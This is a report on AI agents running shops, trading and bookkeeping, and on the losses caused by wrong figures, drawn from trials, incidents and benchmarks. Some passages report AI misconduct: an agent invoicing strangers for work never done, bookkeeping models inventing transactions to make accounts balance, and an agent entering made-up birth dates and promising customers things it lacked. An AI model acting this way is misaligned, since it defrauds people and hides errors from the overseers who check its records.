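The manager's numbers also needed checking. In one message, it set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, gave current revenue as $2,649.20 and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25. The correct gap was $12,350.80, which is $63.55 more. The manager may have combined revenue totals from two different moments. Anthropic doesn't mention the discrepancy, and nothing suggests that it cost the shop money.

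An engineer later asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. One supplier's bulk price ranged from $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and the manager proposed to lock in the midpoint, $0.65, for 400 pounds before it had exact quotes. It calculated the $260 total correctly and labelled the price an estimate, but under the proposed terms the shop would have owed the customer $60 if onions had cost $0.80 in January. The manager dropped the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

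Anthropic concludes that the agents still needed a lot of human support, including help getting out of trouble with customers. The shop could not yet reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

### A simulated year

A simulation makes models easier to compare because each runs the same kind of shop. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change terms after making an offer. Deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

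In late September 2026 the leading models had these scores:

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,514.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,181.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,936.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619.37 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047.03 |

Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best model reached about a quarter of that. Because the figure is an estimate for a strong strategy, it doesn't show that an average shopkeeper would beat the models.

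All five models turned $500 into at least $9,000, so current models can run a simple simulated shop at a profit. Andon Labs found that the best ones kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices, either by negotiating with suppliers or by looking for other ones. This fits the second phase of Project Vend, where looking up prices seemed to help. But a bank balance combines every cause of profit and loss, so we can't tell from a low score whether a model used bad figures or bought products that few people wanted.

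### A store full of candles

In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told an audience that AI performs better in simpler operations. According to Fortune (2026), he considered vending machines one of the company's better businesses, while its shop and café were messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators.

Andon Market, a shop run by an agent called Luna, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) confirms that Luna chose the products and set the prices. Luna also had authority over opening hours, supplier contracts and hiring. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* puts its spending at about $13,000 in the first month. A new shop has to pay for stock and other things before it can sell anything, so this wasn't a $13,000 loss.

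A New York Times reporter, in The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), found an odd selection of stock that included two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and a great many candles. iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes a visit that month, when there were few customers and the two employees didn't seem to have anything to do. Weak demand and a poor choice of stock are the most likely reasons for any early losses. It is also possible that nobody checked how many candles were being ordered, but without the purchase records this is only a guess.

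There is also no good evidence that the agent invented its prices. The products had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) speculates that the agent might be making up its answers, and adds that the employees apparently didn't know the prices either. That would be a weakness even if every price was right, because an employee who doesn't know what a mug should cost can't notice when the agent gets it wrong.

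The shop's website carried a post in the agent's voice, *On Running a Real Business*, dated 13 days after the opening. According to the post, revenue was growing, but the novelty would bring people in only once and could not sustain a three-year lease. The post also mentioned pricing decisions in which the cost data conflicted with the shop's position in the market. Checking the cost data doesn't resolve that conflict, because a price can cover its cost and still be more than customers will pay.

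Profit may also not have been the staff's main concern. The store lead, Felix Johnson, told Axios "We're not pushing sales" and said they were watching what went right and wrong (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

### Three thousand gloves in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, hired the staff and ordered the supplies, while human baristas made the coffee.

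Mona's orders soon caused trouble. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Andon Labs says Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for the strangest purchases. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the shelf displayed items from orders of 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves.

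The eggs and canned tomatoes were wrong for the café in any quantity, so checking the number 120 would not have helped. The agent either didn't know or didn't consider what the kitchen could use. The café did need some gloves and napkins, and the agent probably ordered too many because it forgot its earlier orders. An agent may repeat an order when it can no longer see the first one in its context window. Andon Labs had described the same weakness in its vending agents, which sometimes gave customers false information because the correct information no longer fitted in the context window, or because they forgot to check it with a tool.

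The loss still involved a number nobody had checked, the quantity on the order. A program could have caught the error by comparing each order with the stock on the shelf and the number of customers. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Even at ten purchases a day and one napkin per purchase, 6,000 napkins would last 600 days.

The café's early financial figures combine the cost of these mistakes with the cost of opening. The Associated Press reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left (*Meet Mona*, Daily Sabah, 2026). Futurism, citing the AP, reported that the café had spent over $16,000 and that Andon Labs hoped the losses came mainly from set-up costs.

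About two months after the opening, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with a GPT model. In a post that Petersson showed at a conference, recorded by AI Engineer (2026), the company said Gemini had spent $15,000 with suppliers and taken in $9,000, a loss of $6,000 before fixed costs. The company wrote that Gemini "over-ordered and was easy to fool". The result improved modestly under GPT, but GPT probably inherited the leftover supplies, which would make its spending look better.

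Customers seem to have been losing interest already, judging by sales. If the café took $5,700 in roughly its first month and $9,000 in two, it took only about $3,300 in the second. The trend seems to have continued. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that on many days the agent's token costs, the fees for running the model, matched or exceeded the café's revenue. By then the main problem was weak demand. Better stock control would save money on gloves, but ten customers would still not bring in enough revenue to support a café.

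### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs let three newer models choose their own businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), a test published in December 2026. The test covered 15 online businesses, five per model. All 15 lost money, for a total loss of $2,742.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to accept payments. People were not allowed to help, and the agents couldn't send unsolicited messages to potential customers. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

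| Model | Sales | Revenue | Combined loss of its five businesses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128.00 | $1,282 | $256 |

One of Claude's businesses sold energy-code reports to builders, and another offered same-day printing of funeral programmes. The funeral business lost $503, the most of the 15 businesses, even though it made two sales worth about $338. Nothing published so far suggests that it priced the programmes below their production cost. Faisal attributes the losses of Claude's businesses to heavy advertising.

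Claude's numbers show roughly why the advertising didn't pay. All of its sales came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something. Its 11 sales brought in $697.91, or about $63 each, so each click brought in about $1.08. Faisal gives about 4% as a typical rate for businesses run by people. At that rate the same clicks would have produced around 26 sales and $1,640, still slightly less than the $1,711 that the five businesses spent. They would have needed cheaper advertising or more expensive products as well as better websites.

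The main causes were weak demand and expensive advertising. Both involve forecasts, such as how many visitors will buy, that an agent can hardly verify before it has had any visitors. It can only start with a small budget and update the forecast as results come in. The published results don't show how closely the agents followed this approach.

In the one clear case of invented figures, Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Claude refused to enter a false date. Gemini also promised customers things it didn't yet have. Neither habit has a reported cost, so they don't explain why Gemini's businesses lost the most.

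These results come from five businesses per model over little more than three days, in a holiday season that favours some products over others. New businesses often lose money for much longer. The $2,742 also excludes the cost of running the models, which can exceed all other costs. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a separate 72-hour trial, seven agents earned nothing and spent about $2,800 on computing and $360 on real-world transactions.

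One agent in that trial, running on the model Qwen 3.8, had been told to make as much money as possible. After sending so many emails that its providers blocked them, it invoiced strangers for work it had never done. The invoices from the trial came to $12,431, which was the amount billed, not lost, and Bottleneck Labs voided them at once. A more accurate price list would not have prevented this, because the recipients owed nothing.

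In MMM-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Andon Labs wrote that the model had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. But according to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Andon Labs thought this conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data. It was therefore another unverified numerical claim, though it turned out to be right for the 77 hours of the contest, since a business that spent nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all 15.

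## What have wrong balances, units and formulas cost outside these trials?

Most of the businesses in these trials had small budgets, which limited the damage a wrong figure could do. Some errors elsewhere have involved much larger sums, though the amount in the headline is often very different from the amount anyone lost.

### An agent that gave away its whole balance

In February 2026 Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he wanted it to become a millionaire and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR and put 5% of the supply in the agent's wallet. The agent often bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR for someone who had begged it for money on X, then sent them the tokens with a mocking comment.

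Pash, posting as pashpashpash, explained what went wrong in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. A tool call with an overlong name made the agent's conversation impossible to load, so he had to start a new one. The agent's long-term notes survived in files, but they didn't mention that its wallet already held about 52 million tokens, so that fact was lost with the old conversation. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its earlier messages. From them it relearned its habit of sending tokens to beggars, but it didn't learn its balance.

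A user then asked for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency), worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance, which was 52 million tokens. It treated the whole balance as the amount it had just bought and sent all of it.

The agent had a correct, up-to-date balance but used the wrong formula. The number of tokens bought is the balance after the purchase minus the balance before it, and the agent never subtracted. If the whole holding was worth $441,000, as SolanaFloor reported, each token cost about 0.84 cents and $300 would have bought around 36,000 of them. The agent sent almost 1,500 times as many. It could have caught the error by also reading its balance before the purchase, or by looking up how many tokens the purchase had delivered. Requiring approval for transfers above $1,000 would also have stopped the transfer.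 Forgetting led to the mistake, but an agent that subtracts the earlier balance doesn't have to remember where the other tokens came from.

Some press reports gave a different cause. HODL FM described an X user called Branch's theory that the agent tried to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, also reported a technical error that sent 1,000 times the intended number. Such errors are possible because token software stores amounts as whole numbers of a tiny unit, and the number of decimal places varies between tokens.

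Pash's account is more convincing because the transfer emptied the wallet. If the agent had chosen the right amount and then multiplied it by 1,000, the result would have matched its entire holding only by coincidence. Branch also seems to have got 52,439 by dividing the amount sent by 1,000, so the number isn't separate evidence of what the agent intended. Still, Pash built the agent and was explaining his own mistake. CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request* suggests, without direct evidence, that someone may have staged the transfer to promote the token. It also reports that the agent blamed its inability to do arithmetic, but a model's explanation of its own calculation is weak evidence, as the experiment with 36 + 59 showed.

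The size of the loss depends on how one measures it:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pash's valuation of the tokens | $450,000 |
| SolanaFloor's valuation at the time of the transfer | $441,000 |
| Sikder's valuation at the time of the transfer | $250,000 |
| What the recipient got for them | about $40,000 |
| What the agent had just spent on LOBSTAR | about $300 |

The three largest amounts are notional losses, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by a market price. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes. According to CryptoRank, LOBSTAR had only about $300,000 of liquidity (assets available to trade against) at that point. Each sale pushes the price down for the next one, so nobody could have sold all the tokens at once for $441,000. A more patient seller might have got more than $40,000, since the token's price later rose.

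Pash didn't lose $441,000 in cash either, because strangers had given the agent nearly all of the tokens. The publicity then increased trading in LOBSTAR, and the wallet earned a fee on each trade. Pash said the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. A company that overpaid a supplier by the same factor probably wouldn't profit from the publicity.

Pash learned of the transfer because people on X began tagging him. He first suspected an attack.

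### A price with one factor missing

Moonwell is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on public blockchains. Borrowers deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral is worth too little compared with the loan, anyone can repay part of the loan and take collateral in return. This is called liquidation, and bots do much of it. The programs get their prices from a feed called an oracle.

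One form of collateral is cbETH, a token that represents ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, together with the rewards it has earned. In February 2026 one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. Its price in dollars therefore takes one multiplication:

1.12 ether per cbETH × about $1,964 per ether = about $2,200 per cbETH

On February 15 Moonwell activated an update that left out the second factor. The feed then reported 1.12, an amount of ether, as $1.12.

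Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. Moonwell's programs now valued the deposit at $11.20. Ignoring fees and bonuses, a bot could repay $11.20 of the loan, take all 10 tokens and gain $21,988.80. The borrower would lose the deposit but keep the $10,000, and would have little reason to repay the remaining $9,988.80, which is bad debt. If it stays unpaid, the borrower loses $12,000 overall and Moonwell loses $9,988.80, which together equal the bot's gain.

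Bots took about 1,096 cbETH in this way, worth about $2.4 million on the market and about $1,228 according to the feed. Other users exploited the same error by depositing a little collateral and borrowing cbETH as if each token were worth $1.12. Rekt's *Moonwell*, by an anonymous author, puts the total bad debt at $1,779,044.83, of which $1,033,393 was in cbETH.

Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, detected the wrong price within four minutes and cut new borrowing of cbETH to almost nothing. But the bots could keep liquidating existing loans until the feed was corrected, which required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. According to Moonwell's own report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, nobody could bypass either step.

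Moonwell later proposed to compensate 181 borrowers for the $2.68 million they lost between February 14 and 18. Together they would get about $310,000 immediately and the rest from future fees over 12 months, according to MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026). The plan still needed approval by vote, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026).

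Adding the $2.68 million to the $1.78 million of bad debt would count unpaid debt twice. Under the plan, the borrower's loss is the value of the seized tokens, at $2,200 each, minus only the debt that liquidators repaid. In the example, that would be $21,988.80, which is right only if the borrower repays the rest of the loan. If the borrower doesn't, the unpaid $9,988.80 appears in both totals.

### Who missed the multiplication?

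A Moonwell contributor had submitted the faulty update with a note naming Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. The update then passed human review and a governance vote with 99.1% in favour.

According to Rekt, Claude's additions included a test that each price was greater than zero, which a price of $1.12 passes. Moonwell had no test of whether a price was plausible. A rule rejecting any feed more than 20% from the market price would have stopped the update, since the price was off by 99.95%.

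The security auditor Pashov pointed out Claude's part in the code, and the loss soon became known as a failure of "vibe coding", the practice of letting AI write software with little human scrutiny. He later softened his criticism, saying that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, but he still faulted the project's testing, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy argued that automated tests should catch such errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

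Ohtamaa's argument is stronger, partly because it is unclear whether Claude introduced the error. Rekt blames the AI, but the specific changes it credits to Claude don't include the price formula. Claude, Copilot and the human reviewers all failed to flag the missing factor. People then approved the code, and ordinary programs used the price as they were instructed to. Moonwell's loss therefore came from an unverified figure, but no AI agent acted on it.

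Moonwell had also lost money to mispricing before, and the reports on those losses don't attribute them to AI. In October 2025 a gap between its price feeds and exchange prices led to $1.7 million of bad debt. In a proposal on the voting site Goverland to deal with that debt, Moonwell said its contributors were evaluating new feed configurations. In November a feed valued one token at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that an attacker began borrowing against that price within 30 seconds. The three losses total about $7.2 million, three quarters of which came before the update Claude helped write. A plausibility test would easily have caught the November price as well.

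### Eleven hundred contracts at $34 million

The third case comes from a public body, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a federal cost-cutting office, wrote a tool to find contracts the VA could cancel. He finished the first version on his second day. In June 2025 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation based on the tool's code and its list of more than 2,000 flagged contracts.

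The tool gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and asked it to extract details including the total value. ProPublica explained in a separate analysis that the model sometimes got an outdated version of the contract and sometimes took an irrelevant number from the page. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so it overstated their value almost a thousandfold.

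Simple checks would have exposed these errors. 1,100 contracts for different services are unlikely to all have the same price. At $34 million each, they would have totaled $37.4 billion, about 20 times the $1.8 billion value of the 585 contracts whose cancellation the VA had announced earlier that month. The tool could also have looked up the correct values in USAspending, a public database, instead of using a model to find them.

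In a second pass, the model flagged contracts as ones the VA could do without, again based on their first few pages. The reasons in its output were mostly that a service was not "direct patient care" or that the VA's own staff could do the work. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments.

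The VA may have cancelled some of these contracts because the tool assessed them poorly, but no published evidence links a cancellation to a wrong dollar value. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the values and that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. The misread values may therefore have cost nothing, or they may have made some contracts seem more worth cancelling.

The tool also can't be the reason for most of the nearly 600 cancellations that press reports mention with it. On March 3, two weeks before Lavingia started work, Military Times (2025) reported the plan to cancel 585 contracts. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts, according to ProPublica, and said that the VA's lists contained significant errors. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate. The VA defended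 its process as a careful review at several levels by its own experts.

Reported savings, like reported losses, can be notional. In the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), the $1.8 billion falls to about $900 million after the department subtracts money it had already spent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found larger gaps elsewhere. According to its *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), DOGE reported more than $1.7 billion in savings on a Defense Department contract but saved nothing, because officials had left the contract unchanged.

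### Why ordinary companies rarely appear

In all three cases, outsiders could see the error. Public blockchains record every transfer, so anyone could trace Lobstar Wilde's tokens or count the cbETH that bots took from Moonwell's borrowers. Moonwell's code was public too, including the line that credited Claude. For the VA tool, ProPublica needed a source to provide the list of contracts.

An ordinary company keeps its ledger private. If the engraving shop sells 40 cubes at $45, the $574 loss appears in its accounts only as a poor month. The customer has no reason to complain, and the owner may never find out that the agent guessed. Even an owner who does has little reason to publicise it. Large companies usually have to disclose only losses big enough to matter to investors, and courts hear only the disputes that the parties fail to settle.

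Ordinary companies can also undo many mistakes. A shop can correct an invoice, return surplus stock or ask its bank to recall a payment, but the sender of a blockchain transfer gets the money back only if the recipient agrees to return it. The public record therefore probably overrepresents cryptocurrency cases and unrecoverable losses, which makes it a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary businesses get figures wrong or what a typical mistake costs.

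Incident databases have the same bias because they draw heavily on news reports, and they can add errors. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an entry with AI-generated text, attributes the Lobstar Wilde transfer to a misread request, but by Pash's account the agent understood the request and misread its own balance. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* counts that loss as an AI incident, although it accepts that a human developer could have made the same error. An account of the VA tool in the AI Incident Database states that the inflated values distorted decisions about which contracts to cut, which is more than ProPublica's evidence shows. A researcher counting losses from wrong figures would have to check the original evidence for each entry.

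### What loss surveys measure

Surveys can reach companies that would not publish their mistakes. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries in August and September 2025. EY found that 99% of their organisations had lost money through AI-related risks and 64% had lost more than $1 million. It "conservatively estimated" the average loss at $4.4 million.

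These figures cover far more than wrong numbers. Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025) connects the losses to compliance failures, sustainability setbacks and biased outputs. A company that paid a fine over a biased hiring tool could report such a loss even if all its software's figures were right. The published results don't separate out losses from incorrect prices, balances or forecasts, or from agents that acted on them.

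The survey also covered only large companies. According to Insurance Journal, every respondent had some responsibility for AI at an organisation with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. For a company of that size, $4.4 million is less than 0.44% of a year's revenue. The amounts are executives' survey answers rather than audited losses. EY also has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on managing AI.

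CIO Dive reports that EY put the respondents' combined losses at $4.3 billion. This is roughly the average loss multiplied by the number of companies that reported one (975 × 0.99 × $4.4 million = $4.25 billion), so it is not a separate finding. A company would learn more about what its own agents' wrong figures cost by checking a sample of the agents' figures against their sources.

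## How often are the figures in agents' business work wrong?

Investment memos suit this kind of check, because most of the figures in them should match a company's published accounts. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents each write a memo on each of 30 large companies for each of 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025, for a total of 1,440 memos.

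The agents were Codex running GPT-5.5, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash. The last two wrote each memo in a single response, so they were agents only in a loose sense. Each agent received the company's official documents for the quarter, such as its report to the regulator and its earnings release, and could use nothing else. The agents were told to write 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of key metrics, and not to include unsupported figures.

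Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims, about 54 per memo, and looked for evidence on each claim in the same documents. Before comparing a claim with the evidence, it checked that both concerned the same company, period, measure, accounting basis and unit, so that it wouldn't compare, for example, a quarter's sales with a year's. It recalculated growth rates from the underlying values. It labelled a claim "refuted" only if the evidence directly contradicted it.

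By that standard, between 1.17% (DeepSeek) and 1.77% (Codex) of claims were wrong. The software fully verified 44% of claims and partly verified 35%. Another 12%, such as opinions, contained nothing to check. A further 7.4% could be checked in principle, but the software couldn't settle them. This share ranged from 5.2% for Codex to 10.6% for Claude. These unverified claims outnumber the refuted ones by about five to one. If one in eight of Claude's unverified claims were wrong, its error rate would double.

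Of the 1,063 refuted claims, 774 (73%) gave an incorrect value and 155 (15%) an incorrect growth rate. Nearly all the rest were 132 claims by Codex that a company had not disclosed something that was in the documents. Without those claims, Codex's refutation rate would be 1.19%, about the same as the other agents'.

### From single claims to whole memos

These percentages are claim-level error rates, the share of individual statements that are wrong. Someone about to invest based on a memo needs the document-level error rate, the share of documents with at least one wrong statement.

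Suppose every claim has the same chance p of being wrong and the errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. Each claim is then right with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in a memo are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Codex made about 63 claims per memo, and 1.77% of them were refuted. If each claim had the same independent chance of being refuted, roughly 68% of memos would contain at least one refuted claim (1 − 0.9823^63). The actual share was 37%.

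| Agent | Claims per memo | Refuted claims | Memos with a refuted claim, if errors were independent | Memos with a refuted claim, actual | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% | 1.54 |

The formula overestimates for all four agents because errors cluster, and Codex's errors cluster most. Codex averaged 1.12 refuted claims per memo, but 227 of its 360 memos had none and 25 had six or more. No other agent had more than one memo with six or more refuted claims.

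An agent that gets a fact wrong tends to repeat the error in the summary, the table and the conclusion. In Codex's memo on Home Depot, the hardware chain, the software refuted seven of the 47 claims, but those seven concerned only four facts. Codex gave the wrong sales per square foot twice. It wrote in three places that Home Depot had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, which was 0.8% according to the earnings release. It also wrongly described US sales and foreign sales as undisclosed.

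Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the smallest share of memos containing an error. An investor who wants as many error-free memos as possible would choose Codex, but one who finds an error in a Codex memo should expect about two more in the same memo.

The formula is still useful for setting a target. If errors were independent, a company that wanted 95% of its 63-claim memos to be error-free could tolerate only about one wrong claim in 1,200. Even the most accurate of these agents had an error rate more than 14 times that.

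### Errors the software missed

People reviewed 200 of the refuted claims and agreed with the software on 188 of them (94%), so a few refutations were false alarms. The number of errors the software missed is harder to establish, because Luo and colleagues describe an audit of 500 claims labelled "verified" but their paper has placeholder letters where most of the results should be.

The Home Depot memo contains at least one error that the software didn't flag. It gives sales for the quarter as $39.7 billion, then lists building materials at $52.8 billion, decor at $51.8 billion and hardlines at $48.6 billion. Those three add up to $153.2 billion, nearly four times the quarter's total sales. They are evidently figures for the full year, when Home Depot sold $159.5 billion of goods. For each of the three claims, the software found one of the two numbers in the documents and labelled the claim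 "partially verified".

A claim can also describe something that happened after the quarter ended. The documents don't contradict it, so it may count as unverified even if the memo's whole outlook depends on it. The software compares memos only with the company's own documents, so a memo that copies a mistake from a filing passes.

The agents also had an easier job than many agents in business, since they started with the right documents. In the studies of wrong answers described earlier, agents often went wrong when looking for the right data. The best score on Vals Finance Agent v2, a test in which agents answer analysts' questions, was 60.60% with partial credit in late August 2026, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026). The error rates in the memos are therefore probably lower than those of agents that have to search. However, the memo study used models from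 mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

### A year of bookkeeping

Unlike an error in a memo, an error in a company's ledger carries over into the next month's opening balance. In July 2025 Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, which measured this effect. Models kept the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, using a year of its records. At the end of each month they had to close the books, which means recording that month's transactions and reconciling the accounts. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant (CPA).

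Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after one month. Later in the year, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before working out what the source data meant, then had trouble correcting those entries.

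Penrose also found that models invented transactions to make the totals agree. This is worse than leaving a difference in the books. If the ledger shows $2,000 less than the bank statement, anyone who compares the two can see that something is wrong, but a made-up $2,000 entry makes them match without fixing the error.

Penrose doesn't appear to have published results for newer models, so nobody knows how far a late-2026 model would drift over the same year. The closest recent test is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 160 month-end tasks at ten fictional companies in July 2026. Experts wrote the tasks and an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each.

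Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4% of the criteria overall and all of them in 9.5% of attempts. Each model tried every task eight times, and the most consistent one, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right all eight times on 2.6% of tasks. Of the 160 tasks, 93 were never fully solved by any model.

Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks, found that models did consistently well on them, and kept only the hardest companies, so these numbers aren't error rates for ordinary bookkeeping. The test also covers one month-end at a time, so it can't show whether newer models still drift.

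Errors are again concentrated in some tasks, but this time that helps the models. If Claude Fable 5 had had an independent 56.4% chance of meeting each criterion, it would have got a task with 13.7 criteria completely right about once in 2,500 attempts. It did so about once in ten, because it handled some tasks well throughout and others badly.

One of the published practice tasks also shows that two totals can match and both be wrong. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, had to reconcile a law firm's record of costs it had advanced to clients with the firm's general ledger. Both showed $0.00, and the model reported that they agreed. But both left out $23,500 in fees for contract attorneys, which the firm had wrongly booked as an ordinary expense. The model had found the relevant bills but hadn't opened the document that explained how to treat them.

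### What counts as a correct tax return

Scores on tax tests have risen so quickly that the year of a result matters a great deal. In July 2025 *TaxCalcBench* (2025) had models such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculate tax returns from all the information needed. A return counted as correct only if every line the test examined matched exactly, and the models got fewer than a third right. By October 2026 the best model in *Law And Order* (2026) got 100% on the same set of cases, updated to tax year 2025, while the weakest got none right. The two results aren't directly comparable, because in the later test the models first turned the tax rules into a program, which then calculated the returns.

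*TaxLab*, a late-2026 test from Columbia University's DAPLab, has 55 invented tax cases. Real taxpayers rarely provide everything at once, so each case leaves out some facts, and the agent has to ask a simulated taxpayer for them. The agent has 30 minutes and a collection of official tax guidance. A CPA reviewed every case and marked the most important fields on the return.

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) has 193 corporate tax research questions, each with a list of checks written by tax experts. The main score gives partial credit, but an answer gets zero if it fails any check the experts marked as essential. Invented or unreliable citations can then lower the score by up to 30%. For example, an answer that earns 90% of the points but has only half its citations confirmed scores 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5%.

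The best score depends heavily on which definition of "correct" one uses:

| Test | What has to be right | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPLab | Each important field, counted separately | 91.9% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| DAPLab | The final result of the return | 81.8% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| DAPLab | Every important field on the return | 64.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Vals AI | Partial credit | 77.64% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
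| Vals AI | Every check on the list | 49.22% | Claude Fable 5.1 |

A vendor could honestly advertise a tax agent as 92% accurate even though more than a third of its returns contain a wrong field.

The lower scores don't all reflect wrong figures either. GPT-6 Astra passed every check on only 20.7% of the corporate questions. It gave the shortest answers, and Vals AI thinks it mostly left things out. Questions about numbers and calculations were the easiest category for nearly every model, with a top score of 87.97%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.7% on a separate Vals AI test of Excel modelling, in which workbooks built from scratch can lose points for colour-coding and number formats.

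### Small errors and expensive ones

An error rate counts a $2 mistake in the engraving shop's quote the same as a $1,907 one. Some errors don't affect the final result. In DAPLab's test, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result on 81.8% of tax returns, but no model got every important field right on more than 64.0%. So on at least 17.8% of returns, Fable got the right result despite an error in an important field. The taxpayer would have paid the right amount that year, though the error could cause trouble in an audit or carry over into the next return.

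Other errors would mislead anyone who relied on the figures. In *MBABench-2.0*, the spreadsheet test, some agents' spreadsheets showed staff being paid a full month's salary twice a month, which doubles the wage bill. Another agent's cash balance was off by about 47 million.

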